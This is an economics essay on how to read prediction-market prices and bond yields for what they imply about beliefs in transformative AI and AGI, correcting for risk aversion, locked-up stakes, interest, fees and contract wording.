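The value of k can differ from one trader to the next, so the disagreement about it doesn't need to end with one answer. Suppose a contract pays a dollar if transformative AI arrives by 2035. A translator and a shareholder both think this is 40 percent likely, and both have a relative risk aversion of 2. Suppose also that prices stay steady and the exchange is certain to pay.

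The translator lives on her salary and owns no stocks. She consumes $60,000 a year, and if AI took her job she would have to live on $40,000 from savings and public support. A dollar would then be worth (60 ÷ 40)² times as much to her, so her k is 2.25. The shareholder lives on dividends. He consumes $100,000 a year, which would rise to $200,000 if AI arrived, so his k is (100 ÷ 200)², or 0.25. The table applies the odds rule to both (own calculation).

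| | Translator | Shareholder |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption without transformative AI | $60,000 | $100,000 |
| Consumption with it | $40,000 | $200,000 |
| k | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| Break-even price at a belief of 40% | 60 cents | 14 cents |
| Belief implied by a price of 30 cents | 16% | 63% |

At any price between 14 and 60 cents, the translator gains by buying YES and the shareholder gains by selling it to her. They agree completely about AI. She is buying insurance against losing her job, and he is selling it because he will have plenty of money if he has to pay. (Shares in AI companies might insure her too, if they rose when she lost her job.)

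Either trader's k could also fall on the other side of 1. If AI made translators more productive but they still had to check its work, her salary might double, and her k would be 0.25, the same as the shareholder's. His income might shrink while the economy boomed if private start-ups took business from the listed companies in his index fund. Trammell and Patel point out that private companies' share of American corporate capital has grown from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent.

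### Which trader sets the price

The k in the odds rule is that of the marginal trader, the person who would stop buying or selling if the price moved slightly. The price is above the probability she assigns to transformative AI if she would lose from it, and below that probability if she would gain.

As the translator buys YES, she becomes better off in the world with AI and worse off in the world without it, so her k falls. The shareholder's k rises as he sells. If nothing stopped them, they would trade until their k was the same, which happens at a price of about 23 cents. She would then hold about 45,000 contracts, bought for about $10,300, and a dollar would be worth 0.44 times as much to each of them with AI as without it (own calculation). Only their total consumption matters in this calculation, and it would be $240,000 with AI and $160,000 without it. With enough trading among everyone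 affected, a boom that raised total consumption would therefore push the price below the probability they all assign to AI, even if most people lost their jobs.

Real trading is far below that scale, since most stakes on Kalshi are small. Stakes that size don't change anyone's k much, so the price depends on who trades and how much money they bring. If the traders who want to buy YES as insurance bring more money than those who want to sell it, the price moves toward 60 cents.

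The wage earners with the most to lose from automation often have no savings, so they can't tie up much money in a contract for years. People with large portfolios can sell them as much insurance as they can afford. This suggests that prices of contracts on transformative AI are more likely to be too low than too high, at least when traders expect an orderly boom and their portfolios would share in it.

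That is only a presumption, because the people who trade on AI aren't a random sample of investors. A software engineer with a high salary and few shares has money to bet but could lose his job to AI. An employee of an AI company who holds its stock might see its value multiply in the same year she lost her salary. If traders like the engineer set the price, it would overstate the probability they assign to transformative AI.

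## Correcting for money locked up until a distant settlement date

Whoever sets the price, the translator or the shareholder, has to hand over the stake on the day of the trade. The lockup that follows, during which the money can't earn a return elsewhere, hardly matters for a contract that settles next week. Over five years at 4 percent, though, a dollar in a safe bond grows to about $1.22, and a bet has to promise more than that per dollar staked before it is worth making. (The contract pays a fixed number of dollars, so the relevant rate is the ordinary interest rate, not the real one.)

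### The range of prices at which nobody trades

Lockup discourages traders from taking either side of a bet. Suppose a trader can earn a yearly interest rate r elsewhere and the contract settles in T years. A dollar paid at settlement is worth D = 1/(1+r)^T to her today. If she believes the event has probability p, and a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not it happens, a YES share is worth p × D and a NO share is worth (1 − p) × D.

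NO costs a dollar minus the price of YES. She therefore buys YES only if its price is below p × D, and she buys NO only if the price of YES is above 1 − (1 − p) × D. At any price in between she does nothing:

p × D < price of YES < 1 − (1 − p) × D

At 4 percent a year, a dollar paid in five years is worth about 82 cents today, so D is about 0.82. If everybody thinks the event is 50 percent likely, any price from 41 to 59 cents can persist. If everybody thinks it is 2 percent likely, the range is about 2 to 19 cents. Both ranges are about 18 cents wide because the width is always 1 − D. One YES share and one NO share together tie up a dollar now and return a dollar in five years. Their buyers together lose about 18 cents in present value, and neither wants to bear that loss.

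People trade anyway because they disagree, but lockup means they must disagree by more. The most the optimist will pay for YES and the most the pessimist will pay for NO must add up to at least a dollar. Over five years at 4 percent interest, that requires their estimates to be at least about 22 percentage points apart, so two traders who put the event at 60 and 40 percent can't agree on a price (own calculation).

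An observer usually knows the price and wants to infer the belief behind it. If traders share one belief, rearranging the formula shows that this belief lies between (price − (1 − D)) ÷ D and price ÷ D. A five-year contract at 50 cents fits any belief from 39 to 61 percent, and one at 10 cents fits any belief from zero to 12 percent. If the event also changes the value of money, these figures are risk-neutral probabilities and still have to be converted into beliefs with the odds rule. With a k of 0.25, the 10-cent contract fits any belief from zero to 36 percent (own calculation).

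Lockup can also push prices toward 50 cents. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, started from Manski's model, in which traders bet their whole budget on one side, and added a discount for waiting. Suppose a dollar now is worth 1.1 dollars at settlement and YES costs 80 cents. Traders who put the probability between 78 and 88 percent then stay out (own calculation). Most of that range lies above the price, so a larger share of would-be YES buyers than of would-be NO buyers usually drops out, and the price falls. For a long shot at 20 cents, the effect is reversed and the price rises.

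Werner Antweiler reached a similar result in 2012 by comparing returns. When YES trades at 20 cents, a trader who thinks it is 2 cents too cheap expects to earn 10 percent on her stake. A trader who thinks it is 2 cents too expensive pays 80 cents for NO and expects to earn 2.5 percent (own calculation). If the money is locked up for several years, only the first trade might be worth making.

### Impossible events and the Jesus market

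If everybody is certain that an event won't happen, p is zero and the range starts at zero. With five years to go and a bond paying 4 percent, it ends at about 18 cents. YES can therefore stay at 15 cents though nobody expects the event, because a trader betting against it would have to buy NO at 85 cents and wait five years for a dollar, which is a worse return than the bond's.

The same goes for extinction by 2040. If the exchange pays no interest, NO is worth only the 58 cents calculated earlier, so no seller would correct a YES price of 40 cents (own calculation). Someone might easily mistake that price for a 40 percent chance of extinction.

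Polymarket's contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025 drew about $3.3 million in bets, according to Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ’s Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026). For months NO traded around 96 cents and YES near 4. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* opens with this example, in which NO bought at that price would earn about 4.2 percent by settlement. The 5.5 percent in Bloomberg's headline is the annual return for people who bought NO when YES peaked in April, according to Coinlive.

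These returns are close to what a careful saver could get elsewhere, which suggests that the price was near the top of the range, just under 4 cents for a one-year contract at 4 percent. The NO buyers were in effect lending money for a year, so the price mostly reflected the interest they wanted.

In *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year*, AI alignment researcher Eric Neyman asked why anybody bought YES. He ruled out religious zeal, jokes and bets that the market would settle wrongly, according to Protos' *Why Polymarket users are betting that Jesus Christ will return*. He instead examined an explanation from his friend Jesse Richardson, a Polymarket trader, who thought YES buyers were betting that other traders would need cash.

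Suppose a trader buys YES at 3 cents in a market on the Second Coming. Later, another contract opens that people holding NO want to bet on, so they sell NO to free up their money. NO falls to 94 cents, YES rises to 6, and she can sell for twice what she paid even though the odds of the Second Coming haven't changed.

Something like this happened with a Polymarket contract on Kamala Harris winning Kentucky in 2024, which Neyman thought had a 0.1 percent chance. It traded at 0.3 cents in late October and rose to about 1.5 cents on election day because NO holders wanted cash for other election bets. Anyone who had bought YES in late October could then sell it for about five times what they paid. Neyman suggested replacing the Jesus contract with one that was certain to settle as NO at the end of the year. Traders could still use it to bet on how much Polymarket's users would want money later.

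A new contract, on a return before 2027, drew far more interest. By mid-March 2026 its trading volume had reached $43.8 million and its price was 4 cents, according to Polyguana's *Will Jesus Christ return before 2027?*. Gizmodo's *Checking in on Polymarket* reported that traders had started a second market on whether the first would pass 5 percent, and that the lawyer Ted Frank attributed a jump in the first market's price to it. Anyone betting that the price would pass 5 percent had a reason to buy YES in the first market, whatever their religious beliefs.

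By early May the price of YES was down to 2 cents, according to Orrery's *Will Jesus Christ return before 2027?*. That was about half its mid-March level, though the chance of the event presumably hadn't changed. A buyer of NO in mid-March would have earned about 5.3 percent a year to the end of December, against about 3 percent for a buyer in May (own calculation). The religious site Back to Jerusalem also pointed out that a winning YES buyer could collect her money only if Jesus hadn't taken her with him.

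### Interest, fees and released stakes

An exchange can shrink the range by paying interest on the money it holds. If it pays 3.5 percent a year and a trader could get 4 percent elsewhere, she loses only half a percentage point a year. For a contract that settles in five years, the range narrows from 18 cents to about 2, so a contract on an event everybody thinks is 50 percent likely has to trade between about 49 and 51 cents. The table gives the width of the range in cents for two traders, one who would otherwise hold a safe bond and one who would otherwise hold shares and expects them to return 10 percent a year (own calculation).

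| Years to settlement | 4% elsewhere, no interest on stakes | 4% elsewhere, 3.5% on stakes | 10% elsewhere, no interest on stakes | 10% elsewhere, 3.5% on stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 17 | 11 |
| 5 | 18 | 2 | 38 | 26 |
| 10 | 32 | 5 | 61 | 46 |

Interest on stakes therefore solves most of the problem for savers and much less of it for investors.

Kalshi has paid interest on open positions since October 2024 and Polymarket since September 2025 (Maresca 2026, *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*). Kalshi's rate changes over time. Polymarket pays 4 percent a year from its own treasury and reserves the right to change the rate or cap the total. It checks the value of each user's holdings at a random moment every hour and pays out daily. Polymarket Guide still listed the 4 percent rate in May 2026.

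Polymarket's offer covers only selected contracts. In March 2026 its list had 13 events, including the 2028 presidential election, the 2026 midterms, a ceasefire in Ukraine, and whether Putin, Xi or Netanyahu would leave office before 2027. Neither the Jesus contract nor any contract on AGI was on the list. The correction for lockup depends on whether a contract is listed, so two Polymarket contracts with the same settlement date can need very different corrections.

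Both exchanges pay interest on a position's current value, which may be less than the trader paid. In Maresca's example, a trader buys 1,000 contracts at 50 cents, the price drops to 25 cents, and she earns interest on $250 instead of $500. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* points out that a trader can buy both YES and NO in an eligible market and earn the 4 percent interest without betting on the outcome. She might then demand a return of at least 4 percent from contracts that pay no interest, which would widen their ranges.

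Fees have the opposite effect to interest. MetaMask's *How to trade predictions* lists Polymarket's fee as 0 to 7 percent for orders that accept an existing offer, depending on the type of market, the price and the size of the trade. People who trade through MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet, pay a further 4 percent. If a trader can earn 4 percent a year elsewhere, a one-off fee of 4 percent of her stake costs her as much as one extra year of lockup (own calculation). Such a fee is small relative to the lockup cost of a ten-year contract but very large relative to that of a contract that settles next month.

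Polymarket also releases some of the money early in certain contracts with several competing answers. Suppose three candidates are running, and A and B have almost no chance. NO on A and NO on B together pay $2 if C wins and $1 otherwise, so Polymarket lets a holder swap them for a dollar today and a YES share on C. With five years to go at 4 percent, the pair is worth $1.82, or 91 cents a share instead of the 82 cents each would be worth without the swap. The range for a hopeless candidate's YES price therefore ends at 9 cents instead of 18. With eight candidates, seven of them hopeless, it ends at about 2.5 cents (own calculation). *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* finds that near-certain NO shares in such markets trade closer to a dollar, and closer still when there are more candidates.

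### How accurate long-dated prices have been

The theory predicts that distant long shots will be too expensive and distant favorites too cheap. Page and Clemen tested this using 512,612 transactions from 1,787 markets on the exchange Intrade that opened between 2002 and 2007 and ran for more than about a month. Contracts priced at 20 cents paid out 15.3 percent of the time, and those priced at 80 cents paid out 87.4 percent of the time. In political markets the figures were 10.9 and 92.8 percent. The bias was stronger among prices recorded more than 100 days before settlement than among later ones.

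Ordinary interest can't account for errors that large. The markets ran for 205 days on average, and at 4 percent annual interest, locking up money for that long allows a price range only about 2 cents wide. A contract on an event with a true chance of 15.3 percent could then trade at no more than about 17 cents, not 20 (own calculation). Page and Clemen tested a rule of buying every contract priced above 50 cents and selling every one below, which earned 9.55 percent on average in the later half of their data. A trader would have had to discount the future by 25 percent a year for this profit to vanish.

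They suggest that some traders might do so because money held in one contract can't go into a series of shorter bets. Somebody who earns 2 percent on each of five bets in a row, for example, gains a bit more than 10 percent. This may be why the bias survived even though Intrade already paid a bank's interest rate on balances above $20,000. On that view, r isn't a bond yield for the busiest traders and could be several times higher.

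Newer data from Kalshi and Polymarket show the same drift toward 50 cents but suggest that lockup is a minor cause. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* fits a slope that equals 1 when prices match outcomes and exceeds 1 when they are too close to 50 cents. On Kalshi the average slope is 0.99 in the last hour before the close and 1.32 more than a month before it. At a slope of 1.32, a price of 80 cents corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent (own calculation, ignoring a small separate term for bias toward YES or NO).

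The differences between subjects are harder to explain by lockup. Beyond a month, the slope is 1.73 for politics and 1.74 for sports but 0.96 for entertainment, although locking up money costs the same in all three. Political prices are just as compressed between two days and a week before the close, with a slope of 1.83, when lockup at 4 percent a year costs less than a tenth of a cent. Something else must be keeping political prices near the middle. The study's longest time category is "over a month", so contracts with six weeks left and contracts with three years left are grouped together.

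For short-lived contracts, the time pattern can even reverse. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* examines 23 million Kalshi trades on sports results and finds that prices are accurate in the middle of a contract's life and less accurate near its end.

*When Certainty Is Not Worth It* tries to measure lockup directly. It selects Polymarket contracts in which one side stayed at 90 cents or more for at least a week and takes the highest prices at each distance from settlement. Those prices imply that holders wanted about 3 to 7 percent a year for waiting, depending on how the estimate treats the extremes. In the raw data, the gap between favorites' payouts and their prices grew by about 6 cents for each year of waiting (own calculation from the daily figure). Correcting prices for the implied interest removed 48 to 88 percent of that growth.

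The sample excludes markets in which the favorite later collapsed, and a sample of favorites that never collapsed will look underpriced whatever the interest rate. Favorites in distant contracts have more time to collapse, so this exclusion could produce part of the pattern by itself. Even if the results are accepted as they stand, the correction did little to improve overall calibration. It reduced the squared gap between prices and outcomes by 1 percent for contracts within 30 days of settlement and by 20 percent for those more than 180 days away.

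The largest sample also provides some evidence against the simple lockup explanation. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) covers 588 million Polymarket trades by 2.48 million accounts between November 2022 and March 2026. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar, while purchases at 90 cents or more earned 0.83 cents. If the cost of tying up money kept sellers from correcting overpriced long shots, losses should have been smaller in events where sellers needed less cash, but they weren't. The bias also depends on how the data are weighted, since long shots made a profit of 4.1 percent when related contracts were grouped into events and each event was given equal weight.

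Maresca avoided the problem of unknown probabilities by simulating markets in which language models traded on an event whose probability he had set. He varied the wait, four days or two years, and whether positions earned interest. The longer wait added only 0.72 percentage points to the pricing error, compared with about 6 points in an extension of Antweiler's model. Interest removed about 83 percent of the longer wait's effect on accuracy. Interest had a larger effect on participation. The traders put 17 percent of their wealth into the two-year market without interest, 62 percent with it, and 75 percent into the four-day market. Language models tend to trade more rationally than people do in such experiments, so the small error may be a lower limit. When Maresca wrote, no real contract lasting more than about a year and a half had completed its full term under the new interest policies.

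For a contract a few years out, the range is best treated as extra uncertainty about the price, on top of the biases that short-dated contracts already show. None of these studies includes many contracts that ran for five years, where the range would be widest.

### Selling early, margin and exchange failure

A trader who needs cash can sell her share before settlement, but this doesn't remove the cost of waiting, because the buyer has to wait out the remaining time. At 4 percent interest, a NO share on an impossible event is worth 82 cents with five years left and 92 cents with two years left. Someone who buys at the first price and sells at the second earns 4 percent a year, the same as the bond (own calculation). The money leaves the exchange before settlement only if one person collects both a YES and a NO share and redeems the pair for a dollar.

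Traders will pay to avoid a wait of even a few hours. A Polymarket contract asked whether Russia would capture a railway station in Kostyantynivka by the end of 31 August 2025. Russia had not, but the exchange did not settle the contract until the next morning. In the meantime, some holders of NO sold for around 99.9 cents rather than wait for a dollar. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* finds that the most active buyers in such trades earned a median annualized return of about 6 percent.

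In many contracts, the two sides also wait different lengths of time. A contract on an event "by 2031" can pay YES holders soon after the event happens, but NO holders have to wait until the deadline. Suppose a trader believes the event has a 50 percent chance of happening and, if it happens, will come on average halfway through a five-year contract. YES is then worth about 45 cents to the trader instead of 41, while NO is still worth 41. The range becomes 45 to 59 cents, so its midpoint of 52 cents is above the trader's 50 percent belief (own calculation).

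Margin would shrink the range by letting traders deposit only part of the stake. If both sides deposited 20 percent now and owed the rest at settlement, the five-year range at 4 percent would be about 4 cents wide instead of 18 (own calculation). But the price of an event contract can jump from 20 cents to a dollar in an afternoon, and the losers then owe money they may not have. If the contract is about an economic upheaval, they would owe it during the upheaval. Requiring full payment in advance avoids that risk but costs traders interest.

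The exchange may also fail before settlement. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each year that it fails and traders lose all their money. For a trader who thinks the event is 50 percent likely, the five-year range of prices at which neither side is worth buying widens from 41–59 to 37–63 cents, and the price of an impossible event can reach 26 cents (own calculation). Intrade, whose data Page and Clemen used, stopped trading in 2013. The range widens on both sides if failure is equally likely whether or not the event happens, but a failure caused by the event lowers only the value of YES and belongs in k.

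A disputed outcome can delay payment or send it to the wrong side. Firstpost warned of this risk for the Jesus contract, citing a $14.2 million contract on whether Donald Trump would create a bitcoin reserve in his first 100 days. Traders disagreed about what counted as a reserve. "AGI" is at least as hard to define, so a NO buyer on a long-dated AGI contract would reasonably want extra return for the chance that the exchange adopts a looser definition than hers.

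### When expecting AI raises the interest rate

The calculations so far treat r as independent of the event, but interest rates should rise if enough people expect transformative AI to make them much richer or kill them soon. If r rose from 4 to 10 percent, the five-year range at a belief of 50 percent would widen from 41–59 to 31–69 cents (own calculation). The market would therefore become less informative as more people took the event seriously. An exchange that pays interest could offset this by raising its rate along with market rates, but a fixed 4 percent would fall behind.

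The rate can also differ between the two sides of one contract. A trader who expects transformative AI probably expects shares in AI companies to do well, and so compares the bet with those shares, while a skeptic compares it with a bond.

Suppose the believer sees a 60 percent chance of transformative AI within five years and expects AI shares to return 8 percent a year. She will pay at most 41 cents for YES. If she raises her estimates to an 80 percent chance and a 20 percent annual return, the most she will pay falls to 32 cents (own calculation, ignoring the extra risk of shares). If traders like her set the price, good news about AI would lower it, because they would sell the contract to buy the shares.

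## Applying the corrections to open markets on AGI

Kalshi and Polymarket both list contracts on AGI. The three below depend on whether a company announces AGI, probably because an exchange can check whether a company made a claim far more easily than whether the claim is true. The rules and prices come from sites that republish exchange data: PredictMarketCap's *Will any company announce that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* and ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*.

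| Contract | What pays YES | Deadline | Price of YES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, any company | "any company (public or private) officially announces that it has achieved" AGI | End of 2030 | 62 cents on 28 March 2026 |
| Kalshi, OpenAI | "OpenAI announces that they have attained AGI" | End of 2029 | 44 cents around April 2026 |
| Polymarket, OpenAI | "OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027" | End of 2026 | 12 cents on 3 June 2026 |

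Kalshi settles its OpenAI contract using OpenAI as the only source. Polymarket settles its contract through its usual process of proposals and disputes, which runs on UMA. ClearMarket labels the Polymarket contract "multiple sources, no tie-break", so the rules don't specify which would count if OpenAI's statements and the press disagreed. Struct's *openai announces it has achieved agi in 2025* reproduces the rules of Polymarket's 2025 version of the question, which accepted an announcement by "an official representative" of OpenAI or a consensus of credible reporting.

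Kalshi pays interest on open positions, while buyers of the Polymarket contract probably earned none.

### Reading a price of 62 cents

Kalshi's any-company contract has the longest wait, so it is the best test of the corrections. A company's claim of AGI can settle it, even if nobody examines the system. The company can be any size, so under a literal reading of the rule, a ten-person start-up could settle the contract with a press release.

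The company has to claim AGI for itself. On 6 September 2026 Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. He was congratulating OpenAI on its new model GPT-6 Astra, according to HotNews' *Inteligența artificială generală a sosit*, so his post wasn't a claim about anything Nvidia had built.

OpenAI itself came closer three days before. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended the Astra briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" and added "For me personally, I do think we're there", according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*. He is plainly an official representative, but he was giving a personal opinion, and he also called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The market would pay YES on a loose reading, but on a strict one OpenAI had announced nothing. The Polymarket contract seems to have stayed open, since Benzinga's *Jensen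 Huang Saya AGI Has Arrived* (2026), from 7 September, still had a headline about what bettors thought OpenAI would announce before 2027.

Winners of the Kalshi contract can almost certainly collect, because YES pays soon after the announcement. Even a 2 percent chance that the announcement prevented payment would raise the probability implied by the price from 62 to only about 62.5 percent (own calculation).

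Lockup matters more. On 28 March the deadline was about 4.76 years away, so a dollar paid at the deadline, discounted at 4 percent a year, was worth 83 cents. If Kalshi paid no interest, a price of 62 cents would fit any belief from 54 to 75 percent. The upper figure drops to about 68 percent if an announcement before the deadline would come halfway through the period on average, because YES holders would get their money early. If Kalshi paid 3.5 percent throughout, the price would fit only beliefs from 61 to 63 percent (own calculation).

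That leaves k. An announcement alone changes hardly anyone's wealth. The closest thing to a test so far is Huang's post, and *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) explained why the market didn't react. An announcement might still be a sign that a real economic transformation is about to happen. Suppose one announcement in five comes just before such a transformation, and that no transformation comes without an announcement. Then k for the announcement is 0.85 for the shareholder from the earlier example, whose k for transformative AI was 0.25, and 1.25 for the translator, whose k was 2.25.

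The table applies the odds rule to the two lockup ranges. Its last two rows show what the same 62-cent price would imply if the contract were on explosive growth, such as world output doubling within a year (own calculation).

| Event | Trader who sets the price | k | Belief, with 3.5% interest on stakes | Belief, with no interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Someone whose wealth it doesn't affect | 1 | 61–63% | 54–75% |
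| Announcement | Shareholder | 0.85 | 65–67% | 58–78% |
| Announcement | Translator | 1.25 | 56–58% | 49–70% |
| Explosive growth | Shareholder | 0.25 | 86–87% | 83–92% |
| Explosive growth | Translator | 2.25 | 41–44% | 34–57% |

After adjusting for interest, the announcement contract implies a belief of 56 to 67 percent, depending on who sets the price. Ordinary mispricing widens that range. Yang's formula for Kalshi would turn 62 cents into about 55 percent, while Bürgi and colleagues found contracts above 50 cents slightly underpriced, which would raise the estimate. The narrowest possible interval is probably about 50 to 70 percent.

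For explosive growth, the interval would be 41 to 87 percent before any allowance for mispricing, and the exchange's ability to pay would be much less certain.

The Polymarket contract needs less correction because it had only 211 days to run. Without interest, a price of 12 cents is consistent with beliefs from about 10 to 12 percent, and a k of 0.85 or 1.25 moves either end of that range by less than 3 percentage points (own calculation).

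### Why the wording matters more than k

The interval of 50 to 70 percent is for an announcement of AGI, but most people who look up the price want to know whether AGI will exist. OpenAI's charter of 2018 defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". If a third of announcements came from companies that had built such a system, and there was a 5 percent chance that one existed when nobody had announced it, a 62 percent chance of an announcement would mean a 23 percent chance of AGI. If four-fifths did, it would mean 52 percent (own calculation). These results are 29 points apart, whereas replacing the shareholder with the translator moved the answer by only about 9.

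OpenAI's published results don't settle which guess is closer. Tech Trenches points out that the Astra launch left out GDPval, OpenAI's own test on economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations, which is closer to the charter's definition than any of the mathematics or puzzle scores it did publish. A high GDPval score wouldn't prove AGI either, because the tasks are far smaller than whole jobs. OpenAI has also used another definition, in its 2023 contract with Microsoft, which reportedly tied AGI to systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profit. An event contract with that wording could behave quite differently from one that depends on a press release, since profits on that scale would make many shareholders richer.

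Actual prices show the effect of a smaller change in wording. On 28 March, the contract covering any company traded at 57 cents for a deadline at the end of 2029. A few weeks later, the version limited to OpenAI traded at 44 cents for the same deadline.

The announcer's motives also affect the price. Under the old terms, OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft would have ended once OpenAI was judged to have reached AGI, which gave OpenAI a reason to claim it. On 27 April 2026 the two firms agreed that payments would run through 2030 regardless of technological progress. This removed a reason for OpenAI to announce AGI and a reason for Microsoft to object. The change hardly affected the value of money to an ordinary trader, so if it affected the price at all, it would have done so through the probability of an announcement, not through k.

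### Metaculus and other forecasts without stakes

Metaculus forecasters stake no money on their predictions of when general AI will arrive. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus listed a median of October 2032 for the "first general AI system", from about 1,900 forecasters. The median for "weakly general AI", an easier standard, was 23 August 2028.

A forecaster on a site that awards points stakes no money, so expecting AGI to make her rich gives her no reason to bias her forecast. She also doesn't tie up savings until 2032. In theory points could have the same problem as money, since a good score may mean little to someone living through an economic upheaval, but few people care enough about points for that to matter much.

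A trader who is usually mistaken runs out of money, whereas a careless Metaculus forecaster loses only points, and on a question like this she may not lose them for years. But this difference matters less when the market is small, and the Polymarket contract had traded only about $78,000 by 3 June, too little to discipline many people.

Differences in definition can also make Metaculus forecasts on similar questions move in opposite directions after the same news. Andrews and Farboodi classed the release of a new AI model as good news about the rate of progress if the median date for one Metaculus definition of general AI moved earlier, and as bad news if it moved later. Forecasts on other questions, such as whether human-level AI would exist before 2040, moved toward faster progress on average even around the "bad" releases.

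In March, the any-company contract crossed 50 cents at a deadline somewhere in the first half of 2028 (the exact point is unclear, for a reason given below). That is close to Metaculus's date for weakly general AI and about four years before its date for the stricter version. If k is near 1, as it probably is here, the four-year gap has more to do with how easy it is to make an announcement than with the value of money.

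Forecasts without stakes vary even more outside Metaculus. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee 2026) compares several. LEAP, an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives a median of 2050 for AI that beats the top tenth of professionals at 90 percent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* predicts "AGI 2027". Benaich grades his own predictions each year, and he counted two of last year's ten right, five partly right and three wrong. Lee objects that nobody can grade this one, because it doesn't define AGI. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, also risks only his reputation on his forecast. According to Inc. Russia, he raised his estimate for AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 percent in November 2026.

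Forecasts by AI systems are another option. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that the best of them now equal or beat top humans on ordinary forecasting questions, though nobody yet knows how well they do on less ordinary ones. The same post says that people game the resolution criteria on both prediction markets and Metaculus, so taking the money out doesn't fix a badly written question.

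### Signs that a price is uninformative

Thin trading is the easiest sign to spot. The Polymarket question for 2025 drew $358,000 from 1,000 traders over its life, or about $358 each. Drew's *When Will We Reach AGI* reports that bets on the release of a single OpenAI model came to nearly $10 million. A few enthusiasts can hold a small market at a price that better-informed people would find silly, because those people would earn too little from correcting it to justify the time.

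In a thin market, nobody may be willing to trade at the displayed price. By early November 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* had drawn about $319,000 and showed 18 percent for a valuation between $1.75 and $2 trillion. YES cost 21 cents and NO cost 85, so a seller of YES would have received 15 cents, and the displayed 18 was the midpoint. A similar spread around the 12 cents on OpenAI would run from 9 to 15 cents.

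Prices for different deadlines should also be consistent. On 28 March Kalshi's any-company contract stood at 51 cents for an announcement before April 2028 and at 48 cents for one before July 2028. These can't both be correct probabilities, since anything that happens before April also happens before July. A trader could in principle have bought YES for July and NO for April for 97 cents and been sure of at least a dollar. Over two years, with 3.5 percent interest on the stake, she would have made about 2 cents more than from a bond at 4 percent, and fees might have wiped out that gain (own calculation). So errors of a few cents can last a long time. Prices for later deadlines also look odd. They imply a 1 percent chance that the first announcement comes in 2029 and a 5 percent chance that it comes in 2030, and it's hard to see why 2029 should be so much less likely.

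Lockup alone may explain a low price on a distant contract, as it did the 15 cents for an impossible event in the last section. It can't explain Kalshi's 62 cents, so somebody must expect an announcement, unless the YES buyers are counting on resale. Lockup could explain only about 2 of Polymarket's 12 cents in June, so most of that price also needs another explanation.

The comments and trades on a market can show what people are actually betting on. In the last days of the 2025 contract, one trader paid about $1,750 for NO shares at 99.9 cents each, to earn $1.75 when the market settled. He was in effect lending money for a few days, and his trade reveals almost nothing about his view of AGI. When the comments are mostly about how the exchange will resolve the question, or whether it will pay at all, the price is partly a bet on the exchange. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* records the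 traders' word "rulescuck" for someone who predicts the event correctly but loses on a technicality in the rules. After Brockman's remark, buyers of both YES and NO on OpenAI's announcement had reason to fear losing this way.

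## Reading expectations of transformative AI from bond yields

Government bonds avoid several problems of the AGI contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket. A few enthusiasts can't move the market for American government debt, and nobody has to decide whether a company has announced AGI. Some bonds also run for 30 years, much longer than any exchange's contract.

Inflation-linked bonds are best suited to this purpose because their payments rise with consumer prices. Their yields are therefore real interest rates, which can be read without a guess at how much inflation investors expect. The United States has sold such bonds since 1997 as Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS).

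Suppose a couple become convinced that AI will make them several times richer within 15 years. They have little reason to spend less now to have more money then, so they stop saving and perhaps borrow. Their neighbor stops saving too, because he thinks AI will kill everybody within 15 years. If enough people behaved like either the couple or the neighbor, governments and companies would have to offer higher interest to find lenders. Expected abundance and expected extinction therefore both push long-term real interest rates up, and you can't tell from the rate alone which one people expect.

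### The Ramsey rule

The Ramsey rule, named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey, puts a number on this:

r = ρ + G ÷ σ

Here r is the real interest rate over some period, G is the yearly growth of consumption, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future for reasons other than growth. Those reasons include impatience and the chance that nobody will be alive to spend the money, so an extinction risk of 1 percent a year adds about one percentage point to ρ. The elasticity of intertemporal substitution, σ, measures how readily people move spending from one year to another when the interest rate changes. In the simplest models, 1 ÷ σ equals relative risk aversion.

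The rule is a special case of the earlier result that an asset's price is the average of its payoff times the stochastic discount factor. A safe bond pays the same in every outcome, so its price per dollar of payoff is the average discount factor. Suppose impatience alone makes people value a dollar next year at 99 cents, consumption will grow by 2 percent and relative risk aversion is 1. A bond that pays a dollar next year then costs 0.99 ÷ 1.02, or about 97 cents, and yields 3 percent. If consumption will grow by 30 percent, the bond costs 76 cents and yields 31 percent. If growth is 2 percent but there is a 5 percent chance that everyone dies during the year, it costs 92 cents and yields a little over 8 percent (own calculation).

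The predicted rate depends heavily on σ, which economists usually set between 0.2 and 2. With ρ at 1 percent, growth of 30 percent a year implies a real rate of 16 percent if σ is 2, and 151 percent if σ is 0.2 (own calculation). Both are far above any real rate that rich countries have seen in normal times.

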